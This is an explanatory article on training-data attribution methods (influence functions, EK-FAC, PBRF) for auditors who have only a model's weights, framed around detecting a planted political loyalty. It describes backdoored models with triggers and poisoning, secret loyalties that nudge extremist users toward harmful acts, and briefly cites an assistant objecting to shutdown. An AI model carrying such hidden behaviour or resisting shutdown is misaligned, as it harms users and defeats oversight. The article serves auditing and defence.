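# Training-data attribution for auditors who have a model's weights but not its training data

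## What training-data attribution is, and what a weights-only release withholds

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behavior of a machine-learning model. Researchers use it to find out where a language model picked up an answer, a skill or a prejudice. The methods are designed for people who have the training data. Outside auditors, who examine a model but do not belong to the organization that trained it, usually lack that data because most capable models that anyone can download are released without it.

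Suppose such an auditor downloads an assistant model and questions it. Most of the conversations are unremarkable, but in some of them, when an election comes up, the assistant favors one named politician and criticizes every rival. The auditor saves one of these exchanges, both prompt and response, and wants to know whether someone trained the model to do this. In attribution, the saved exchange is called the query, the output whose origin needs explaining. The case is invented, but Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built assistants much like this one from Qwen-2.5, Alibaba's family of downloadable models.

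### How training leaves its mark

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens which really do come next get higher probabilities. The measure of error is the loss. For a text $z$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and with $\theta$ standing for all the parameters together, it is

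$$L(z, \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A token with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to this sum, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$, is a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss on that text would change if the parameter moved slightly, so that the list as a whole describes the small changes that would alter the loss fastest. For a model with seven billion parameters, the gradient of a single sentence has seven billion entries. Training software computes the gradient on a batch of texts and moves every parameter a small step against it:

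$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. (Real training recipes refine this rule, but the principle is the same.) A text affects the model only through such steps, and each step lands on top of all the earlier ones. The finished parameters carry no record of which text moved them where, which is why attribution has to estimate.

Developers train models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages in unusual detail. Pretraining came first and took most of the computing power. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen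 material. Developers call a model at roughly this point, before it is trained to be an assistant, a base model.

Fine-tuning comes next, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. For the K2-Horizon flagship, this included 330 billion tokens of demonstrations of good responses. It also included reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and the update favors whatever succeeded. Much of the text that shapes a model in reinforcement learning is therefore its own output. For an auditor, the corpus is everything the model trained on in all these stages.

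The politician could have entered at any of them, and someone outside the developer's staff may be responsible. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that downloadable models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes across jurisdictions, and that these long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce a harmful behavior. The auditor's copy may have been trained on two or three datasets held by parties who have had no contact with each other.

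### What is in the download

A weights-only release, often called "open-weight", consists of a model's parameters and a description of its architecture, the formula that the parameters fit into. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a typical example. NVIDIA hosts a copy, and its model page (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the design in some detail, including the 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The page lists the size of the text data, the size of the image data and the collection method as "Undisclosed".

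Kimi K3's documentation says less about the size of its training data than most, but is otherwise typical. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of the 27 releases they class as open-weight, 23 gave the size of the data, five met the criterion for explaining how the developer acquired it, and two met the criterion for breaking it down by language. None met the criteria for a breakdown by subject domain, for data that others could replicate, or for access to the training code. The criteria are strict, so a release that fails one may still disclose partial information. Still, an auditor can usually find out how large the corpus was, but hardly ever what was in it.

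Disclosure also doesn't reliably improve as a family of models matures. In 24 comparisons of successive releases, Ul Islam and Zaman found that the disclosure score fell eleven times and rose six times. The report on Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and the share of each, but the later Llama reports they examined have no equivalent. Their count also leaves out fine-tuning data, which is where Lamerton and Roger planted their politician.

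Sometimes the base model is missing too. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba released no base version of Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models for openness, judges the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models too closed for serious auditing because their pretraining and instruction-tuning data are private. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the same index, made a similar complaint about the French model Mistral Large 3. The index's judgment seems too harsh for auditing in general, since anyone with the weights can test a model's behavior and inspect its internals, but it applies much more strongly to attribution.

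A fully open release adds the data and the code. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest example. Ettinger and colleagues published the token mixes used in each stage of training, the larger pools they drew them from, and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Some projects release more. *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with 386 saved training states and the data order, which is the sequence in which the texts went through training, so anyone can reconstruct the text used at a particular step.

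| Item | Weights-only release | Fully open release | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights and architecture | Yes | Yes | Run the model, and compute the gradient of any text |
| Base model | Sometimes | Yes | See whether the favoritism predates fine-tuning |
| Corpus | No | Yes, or the means to rebuild parts of it | Search and score the texts that the model learned from |
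| Intermediate checkpoints | Rarely | Yes | Find the stage at which the favoritism first appears |
| Data order | No | Sometimes | Tie a change in the model to the texts of that step |

Researchers already use checkpoints this way. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes language models, traced those changes stage by stage in models from the OLMo and Apertus families, because their developers had saved a copy after each stage. With such a model, the auditor could find the stage at which the politician appears and then read that stage's data.

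Even a "fully open" release may not include all the training data. The K2-Horizon release contains 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, but for the later stages it supplies programs that users must run to generate the data themselves. A language model may produce different text when the programs are rerun, and an auditor looking for a few planted examples would want the originals. A more serious limit is that few models are fully open. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Swiss family of fully open models, describes such models as increasingly rare and acknowledges that they trail weights-only models in capability. Auditors studying the models people prefer to use will therefore mostly have only the weights.

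### Attribution, membership and reconstruction

The auditor's suspicion can turn into three different questions, and discussions of training data often run them together.

Attribution means identifying which training examples caused the response. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) defines this counterfactually, as how the model's parameters, and therefore its outputs, would change if one more copy of a given example were added to the training set. Membership is whether a given text was in the corpus. A developer can settle that by letting outsiders check texts against the data. Without such help, an outsider must infer it from the model's behavior, which is called membership inference. Reconstruction means working out what some or all of the corpus contained. Ul Islam and Zaman cite earlier work that recovered training examples, some containing personal information,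 from a model's outputs.

Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. If the auditor establishes that a campaign speech by the politician was in the corpus, many other political texts were probably there too, and the speech may have had no measurable effect on the query. Even recovering a thousand training documents word for word, which would be remarkable, would not show which of them affected the query, or whether the ones that did are among the thousand. Attribution also depends on the other two questions, because an attribution method only ranks the texts it is given, called candidate examples, and some text will rank first whether or not the true cause is among them.

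The auditor most wants to know whether someone trained the behavior in on purpose, but even perfect attribution identifies only which texts caused it. For evidence of intent, the auditor would have to read the top-ranked texts. If they are ordinary newspaper articles, the favoritism is probably an accident of what the developer collected. Several thousand near-identical synthetic dialogues praising the same man would be hard to explain as an accident.

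### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A planted behavior is one that somebody deliberately put into a model and concealed. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry least about a political slant that shows everywhere, because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily, and more about behaviors that stay hidden most of the time.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that writes sound code unless its input contains a certain passphrase, such as an odd variable name, in which case it writes exploitable bugs. The attackers have insiders add the passphrase to the files of the companies they are targeting.

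A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a specific person or organization, called the principal (Kwon et al., *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, 2026). For example, Lamerton and Roger's Qwen models encourage users who already show extreme views toward extreme and harmful acts that would benefit one politician, and otherwise behave as normal assistants. A secret loyalty differs from a backdoor in degree. A backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed result, while a loyalty responds to a kind of situation and may take forms that nobody wrote down beforehand. This difference would matter to an auditor who had the training data, because the examples behind a backdoor are likely to share a string that a text search can find once somebody knows it, while those behind a loyalty may share only a theme.

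A backdoor may also come from very few documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Undisclosed favoritism can arise without anyone planting it. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model, Grok 4, that regularly consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI built the model and called the behavior unintended. An outsider could not have judged from a handful of conversations whether to believe that, and the auditor in the politician example is in the same position.

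### Three ways to attribute

The most direct way to learn how a training example affected a model is to retrain the model without it and compare the two. *Concept Influence* (2026), a paper on newer attribution methods, says this method, leave-one-out retraining, takes too much compute to be practical even for small models. Variants that retrain on many subsets of the data can need tens of thousands of training runs, according to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), which deals with image generators.

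Gradient-based methods estimate what retraining would have shown by comparing the trained model's gradient for the query with its gradient for each candidate example. Influence functions are the best-founded of these methods. Gradient-based methods avoid the computation of retraining, but *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that many of them rely on simplifying mathematical assumptions about the model and its loss.

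Similarity methods look for the training texts that most resemble the query, either in their wording or in the model's internal representation of them. This takes little compute, but it measures resemblance rather than influence on the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of retrieval and explicitly makes no claim that the retrieved texts influenced the output.

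The auditor in the politician example cannot retrain the model without its corpus. Gradient-based and representation-based methods remain technically possible, because the weights are enough to compute a gradient or a representation for any text. But the obvious texts to score are in the corpus that the developer kept, so the auditor has to find substitutes, and gradient-based scoring needs a separate gradient for each one. It is unclear whether an outsider has the resources for this, and whether a score means anything when the model may never have seen the text being scored.

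## How influence functions and EK-FAC score a training example

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled it up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. The score is the product of the query's gradient, the inverse of the model's curvature, and the candidate example's gradient. An auditor who has only the weights can compute the query gradient exactly, but needs suitable texts to estimate the curvature and compute the candidate gradients.

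### From extra weight to a score

Suppose a developer trained a model on $N$ texts and found the parameters $\theta^*$ that make the average loss $\bar L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$ as small as possible. Now give one text $z_m$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best parameters shift a little, and they become a function of that weight:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \bar L(\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z_m, \theta).$$

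Setting $\varepsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding one more copy of $z_m$ to the corpus, and setting it to $-1/N$ to deleting $z_m$, if it was there.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla \bar L(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Since the left side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ varies, its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero as well. Taking that derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

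$$H\, \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as the parameters move in each direction.

The auditor cares about the saved exchange more than about the parameters. Grosse and colleagues therefore measure the log-probability that the model gives to the response after the prompt. By the chain rule, its rate of change is its own gradient multiplied by the shift in the parameters. The loss on the response is minus its log-probability, so the two minus signs cancel, and the result is the influence score:

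$$\text{score}(z_m) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_m,$$

where $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the query's response and $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss on the candidate. A positive score means that more weight on the candidate would make the response more likely. If the auditor's candidates included the dialogues that taught the assistant to favor its politician, they should receive high positive scores.

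For each query, software multiplies the query gradient by the inverse curvature once, then takes the dot product of the result with each candidate gradient. This order avoids repeating the curvature step for every candidate.

### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the query gradient is $(1, 1)$. One candidate has the gradient $(2, 0)$ and the other has $(0, 1)$. Their plain dot products with the query gradient are 2 and 1, so the first candidate ranks higher.

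Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Dividing the query gradient by the curvature gives $(0.25, 1)$. The first candidate now scores $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ and the second scores $1 \times 1 = 1$, which reverses the ranking.

Dividing by the curvature makes sense because the rest of the training data pulls the parameters back after each push. With a step size of 0.1, every training step undoes 40% of any displacement in the steep direction, where the curvature is 4, and 10% in the shallow direction, where it is 1. If a candidate pushes at every step, the displacement grows until the pull balances the push, at which point the displacement equals the push divided by the curvature. A push of 2 in the steep direction settles at 0.5, while a push of 1 in the shallow direction settles at 1. (Both are multiplied by the same small factor $\varepsilon$, which does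 not affect the ranking.) A candidate with a large gradient can therefore have little effect on the finished model if many other texts constrain the same parameters.

### Why a damped Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian

The derivation assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the parameters. This assumption fails for large language models in two ways. First, they have so many parameters that many different settings fit the data equally well, so the Hessian may have directions of zero curvature, in which case it has no inverse. Second, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the Hessian may have directions of negative curvature, which would make the calculation score a helpful candidate as harmful.

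Researchers therefore substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix,

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[ J^\top H_{\hat y}\, J \right].$$

The Jacobian $J$ records how each of the network's outputs changes when each parameter changes, and $H_{\hat y}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The average is over the training inputs. The full Hessian has another term, which arises because the outputs are nonlinear in the parameters. Gauss-Newton drops that term by treating the network as linear near its current parameters. The resulting approximation never has negative curvature, because the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the outputs.

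It can still have zero curvature, so a small constant $\lambda$, the damping, goes onto the curvature in every direction:

$$\text{score}(z_m) = g_q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_m.$$

Damping also affects the ranking. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the two-parameter example that would be 0.25, giving scores of about 0.47 and 0.8 and leaving the order unchanged. At $\lambda = 2$ both candidates score one third. Above 2 the first candidate leads again, as it did under the plain dot product, because the damping outweighs the difference in curvature. Two auditors with the same model and texts could therefore name different texts as the most influential if they chose different damping.

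### How K-FAC and EK-FAC make the curvature manageable

For a model with seven billion parameters, $G$ would have 49 quintillion entries. No computer can store that, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang avoided writing the matrix out by using LiSSA, an iterative algorithm that approximates the product of the inverse and the query gradient. But LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every query.

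Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, replaces the matrix $G$ with a compact approximation. It relies on the fact that, for language models, $G$ equals the average of $\tilde g \tilde g^\top$, where $\tilde g$ is a "pseudo-gradient". To compute a pseudo-gradient, the software runs a text through the model, samples each next token from the model's predictions, and takes the gradient as if the sampled tokens were the correct ones.

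Within one layer of the network, the pseudo-gradient at a single token has a simple structure. It is the product of the layer's input values $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its outputs. K-FAC first ignores any curvature that links different layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. It then treats $a$ and $s$ as statistically independent, so that the average of a product becomes a product of averages:

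$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ a a^\top \otimes s s^\top \right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[ a a^\top \right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[ s s^\top \right] = A \otimes S.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another and arranges the products in a larger matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its exact block would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, whereas $A$ and $S$ together have about 285 million. The approximate block is also easy to invert, because the inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$.

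K-FAC's main weakness is its assumption that $a$ and $s$ are independent. Suppose that for one input and one output of a layer, $a^2$ and $s^2$ are both 2 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the other half. Each averages 1, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as $1 \times 1 = 1$, but the true average of $a^2 s^2$ is 2.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, which Thomas George and colleagues published in 2018, repairs part of this error. The software first finds the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which together define a set of perpendicular directions in the layer's parameter space. K-FAC would estimate the curvature in each direction by multiplying an eigenvalue of $A$ by an eigenvalue of $S$. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one directly:

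$$\Lambda_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( (Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top \tilde g \right)_i^2 \right],$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors. To apply the inverse, the software rotates the query gradient into these directions, divides each coordinate by $\Lambda_{ii} + \lambda$, and rotates the result back. The two-parameter example needed no rotation, since its directions were already the two parameters.

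Language models complicate the curvature estimate because the gradient of a text is a sum over its tokens, and the tokens are related. The curvature for a 500-token text would be 500 times that of a single token if the tokens' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, and 250,000 times if they all pointed the same way. Grosse and colleagues fit $A$ and $S$ as though tokens were unrelated, then measure $\Lambda$ on gradients summed over the whole text, which partly corrects the error. They also use only the layers that process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The layers they use contain most of the parameters, but the scores miss any influence that runs through the attention layers' own weights.

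### What data each part of the score needs

| Part of the score | What it takes to compute it | What an auditor with a weights-only release can do |
|---|---|---|
| Query gradient | The weights and the saved exchange | Compute it exactly |
| Curvature | The weights and a sample of texts like those the model trained on | Estimate it from substitute texts |
| Candidate gradients | The weights and every text to be scored | Compute them for any text at hand |

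An auditor can estimate the curvature from a sample of texts, even though its definition covers the whole training set. The pseudo-gradients use tokens drawn from the model as targets, so the texts serve only as inputs. They should still resemble the training data, because a sample from the wrong source may distort every score. Each candidate's gradient requires its own pass through the model, and in a search of a whole corpus these passes are the largest part of the computation.

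### Whether the scores predict retraining

The obvious check on an influence score is leave-one-out retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and found that how well the predicted effects matched the actual ones depended heavily on the network. They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a network of 2,600 parameters trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 on the test image that the network handled worst. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network, it was 0.22. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15 for both images they tried.

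Depth explained only part of the result, since some deep networks trained on a set of small color photographs scored above 0.6. Retraining was also an unreliable standard. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes over all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Changes that large would make the effect of deleting one photograph hard to detect.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the mismatch to five sources. Three arise because the calculation describes something other than retraining. It starts from the finished model instead of random parameters, leaves out changes that would come merely from training for longer, and uses damping, which holds the parameters near their current values. The other two are approximation errors: the formula replaces a curved response with a straight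 line, and the solver finds the inverse only roughly. In most of their networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

They then defined the procedure that the scores do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters as the developer left them, whether or not training had reached a minimum. In the notation used here, the PBRF is

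$$\theta^s(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(\hat y_i(\theta), \hat y_i(\theta^s)\big) + \varepsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

The first term uses the Bregman divergence

$$D_i(u, v) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(v) - \nabla \ell_i(v)^\top (u - v),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training text $i$ as a function of the model's outputs. It grows as the outputs move away from those of the finished model, and it is zero when they stay put. The last term penalizes movement in the parameters. In plain terms, the procedure takes the finished model and trains it slightly more on $z_m$, while holding its parameters and its predictions on everything else close to where they were. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to steer a model's internal activity, the damped Gauss-Newton score is the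 exact influence for this procedure and not an approximation to something else.

Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with all three alternatives on networks trained on handwritten digits. The figures are rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
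| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap between the first column and the last is too wide to be due to chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice, and it describes the PBRF as one classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions.

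The PBRF gives the scores a definite meaning, and Bae and colleagues show that it can still identify mislabeled training examples. But it arguably changes what the method is meant to estimate, since it doesn't show what would have happened if a certain text had been left out of training. The PBRF also doesn't require $z_m$ to have been in the corpus. A high score means that the finished model would respond strongly to a little more training on the text, but it doesn't establish where the behavior came from.

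### The 2023 tests on language models

When Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC in 2023, they used the PBRF as the standard, partly because retraining a language model for each deleted text would have taken far too much computation. They computed scores for 500 random training examples at a time and correlated them with the PBRF. On small networks, EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was much faster over several queries. Both beat the plain dot product of gradients, so including the curvature improved the scores. The same held for a language model with 810 million parameters, tested on five queries.

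Grosse and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on their larger models, which went up to 52 billion parameters. For those models, the evidence is that the top-ranked texts look relevant. One query was an exchange in which an assistant objected to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top texts merely shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. This is encouraging, although a reader who expects a connection can often find one. Grosse and colleagues also say they did not test how well the PBRF reflects what happens in training, and they expect it to miss abrupt changes such as the formation of a complex new mechanism inside a model.

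In the study, influence scores were very sensitive to word order. A text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. When an auditor searches for planted behavior, a speech that praises the politician before mentioning the election might therefore score close to zero on the auditor's query, even if it is on exactly the right subject.

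The other finding is that single texts rarely had much influence on a response. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of the text would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a text that reached 1. Most responses seem to have come from many texts that each contributed a little. A planted behavior may come from fewer examples, but it usually still depends on a group of them, such as the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite.

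Adding up individual scores is a risky way to measure a group's influence. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation became much less accurate as they removed more examples at once. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) defines a version of the PBRF that increases the weight of every example in a group at once, and uses that full response as the standard for judging simpler estimates. For an auditor with a suspicious cluster of dialogues, this group response would be a better check than a sum of scores.

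### Better solvers and random training

EK-FAC is an approximation, so errors in its inverse curvature might explain some of the poor record of influence functions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* with an algorithm named ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it with an iterative solver. ASTRA also uses EK-FAC to rescale the solver's steps, so that the solver makes progress in shallow directions as well as steep ones. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while the solver can need thousands without EK-FAC.

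Wang and colleagues instead tested the scores against real retraining, with a stronger signal than deleting one example gives. They trained models on 100 random halves of the data and checked whether the summed scores for each half predicted the result. ASTRA's rank correlation with the outcomes was around 0.5 in many settings. Averaging scores from several models, each trained from a different random start, often raised it to 0.6. On a convolutional image network, where EK-FAC makes extra assumptions, the averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

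These results are considerably better than the early ones and suggest that the method can usefully predict the effect of retraining when the calculation is accurate and the change to the data is large. But the only language model tested was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and checking the predictions even for that model required fine-tuning 1,000 models. An outside auditor also couldn't use the averaging, because it requires several models trained on the same corpus and the auditor has only one.

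Wang and colleagues also found that the calculation's predictions became clearly worse when they restricted it to directions of high curvature, leaving out the shallow ones. This fits the two-parameter example, in which the shallow direction decided the ranking. It is a reason to be careful with heavy damping, which suppresses shallow directions.

Randomness is a separate difficulty. Two training runs on the same corpus produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the texts differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution should predict how the whole spread of possible models would change, not just one model. On this view, influence scores fail to match leave-one-out retraining mostly because of noise, since deleting one example shifts the spread so slightly that it takes many runs to detect. The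 paper also reports an effect that ordinary scores miss, in which removing certain training examples changes how much results vary from run to run but barely moves the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give influence functions a firmer mathematical basis by relating them to unrolled differentiation, a method that follows an example's effect through every step of training, including how later steps weaken it. They prove that, as training goes on, the result of unrolled differentiation converges to the influence formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. This generalizes the balance between push and resistance in the two-parameter example, and it doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training.

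The proof assumes that the step size shrinks suitably and that the run settles into a local minimum. Language model training often stops well before reaching one, so for these models the theorem gives reason to expect reasonable scores but doesn't guarantee them. Randomness also remains a problem for the auditor, because the downloaded model came from a single run, and a method that is right about runs in general may be wrong about that one.

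### Models trained in several stages

The formula has one loss and one curvature matrix, but an assistant model is trained in several stages on different data. After fine-tuning, its parameters lie near a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, which need not be a minimum of the pretraining loss. A pretraining text affects such a model only through the starting point it helped set for fine-tuning. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that influence functions cannot distinguish the effect of a pretraining example from that of a fine-tuning example, because they use only the final model.

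Grosse and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring only pretrained models, even though many of their queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant. Their results therefore concern why the pretrained model could produce a response, not why the assistant gave that response rather than another.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended the formula to two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. They note that the simplest approach, using the fine-tuned model in every part of the ordinary formula, is formally valid as long as both stages produce the same kind of output, but fails if fine-tuning replaced the final layer. A model converted into a yes-or-no classifier, for example, no longer gives next-token probabilities, so it has no pretraining loss to differentiate.

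Their solution links the stages by assuming that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained parameters $\theta^{\text{pt}}$:

$$\theta^{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^{\text{pt}} \rVert^2.$$

Extra weight on a pretraining text $z$ moves $\theta^{\text{pt}}$ by the usual amount, $-H_{\text{pt}}^{-1} g_z$ per unit of weight. Differentiating the condition for the fine-tuned minimum shows that $\theta^{\text{ft}}$ then moves by $\alpha (H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1}$ times that shift. Dropping the constant $\alpha$, which does not change the ranking, gives

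$$\text{score}(z) = g_q^\top \left( H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I \right)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\, g_z.$$

The query gradient comes from the fine-tuned model and the candidate gradient from the pretrained one. The new factor accounts for how much of the pretraining effect remains after fine-tuning. A tenth of the shift remains where the fine-tuning curvature is nine times $\alpha$, and all of it remains where the fine-tuning loss is flat. EK-FAC approximates both curvature matrices, each from a sample of data from its own training stage.

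Actual fine-tuning usually includes no such penalty, so the link is an assumption added afterwards. To support it, Bao and colleagues measured two pairs of models and found that fine-tuning had moved the parameters by at most 8% of their overall size.

They tested the method on BLOOMZ-560m, a small multilingual model, by asking it factual questions and checking whether the top-ranked sentences stated the relevant facts. The two-stage score beat the single-stage score and the simpler baselines at low damping. At high damping the methods performed nearly the same, much as in the two-parameter example. They called even the best result "far from perfect retrieval". The test was also easier than an auditor's task, because they had put the correct sentences in each pool of a few hundred candidates.

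A top-ranked text may not support the response. Another model, dolly-v2-3b, answered China when asked where fortune cookies originated. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence says that the cookies are not a tradition in China and describes similar ones made in Japan in the 19th century. The article is on the right topic, but an auditor couldn't cite it as the source of the mistake without further evidence.

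Bao and colleagues report timings for single-stage EK-FAC on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. Preparing the curvature took 1.168 hours, after which scoring 500 candidates for a query took 3.574 seconds. EK-FAC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.612 with those from a slower solver for the same formula, compared with 0.518 for LiSSA and 0.219 for the plain dot product. Leaving out the attention layers lowered EK-FAC's correlation to 0.523. These correlations measure how well EK-FAC calculates the formula, not how well the formula predicts retraining.

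An auditor may not need the two-stage formula. If someone planted the politician during fine-tuning, as Lamerton and Roger did in their experiments, the single-stage formula applies to the fine-tuning examples, with curvature from that stage. But the auditor doesn't know in advance which stage to suspect. To check pretraining as well, the auditor needs the base model, which some developers never release. The auditor also has to account for every stage in between, and Bao and colleagues did not test their method on reinforcement learning.

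## What attribution costs in compute and storage

An influence search requires estimating the curvature of the model's loss, computing a gradient for every candidate text, and storing those gradients if later queries will use them. The candidate gradients are usually the largest expense. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining did, so almost no outsider can afford it. Searching a fine-tuning dataset or a few million substitute texts costs from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars.

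### Why a full search costs as much as pretraining

When a model reads a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which produces the gradient, takes about twice as much arithmetic, because it works out how the loss depends on both the inputs and the weights of every layer. That makes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with $P$ parameters on $T$ tokens therefore takes about

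$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6PT$$

operations. Attribution runs the same two passes on every candidate, so if the candidates are the whole corpus, the search costs as much as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues put this in the millions of dollars for the models of 2023.

A naive method repeats that computation for every query. The gradient of a candidate doesn't depend on the query, so in principle the software could compute it once and keep it. But each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes (GB) for a model with eight billion parameters, as Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) note in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, so software that works with full gradients discards each one after use. Ten queries on ten different days would take as much compute as ten pretraining runs.

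Fitting EK-FAC's curvature takes two more passes, but only over a sample of texts. With $T_c$ tokens in that sample and $m$ passes over the candidates, the total is about

$$C \approx 6P\,(2T_c + mT).$$

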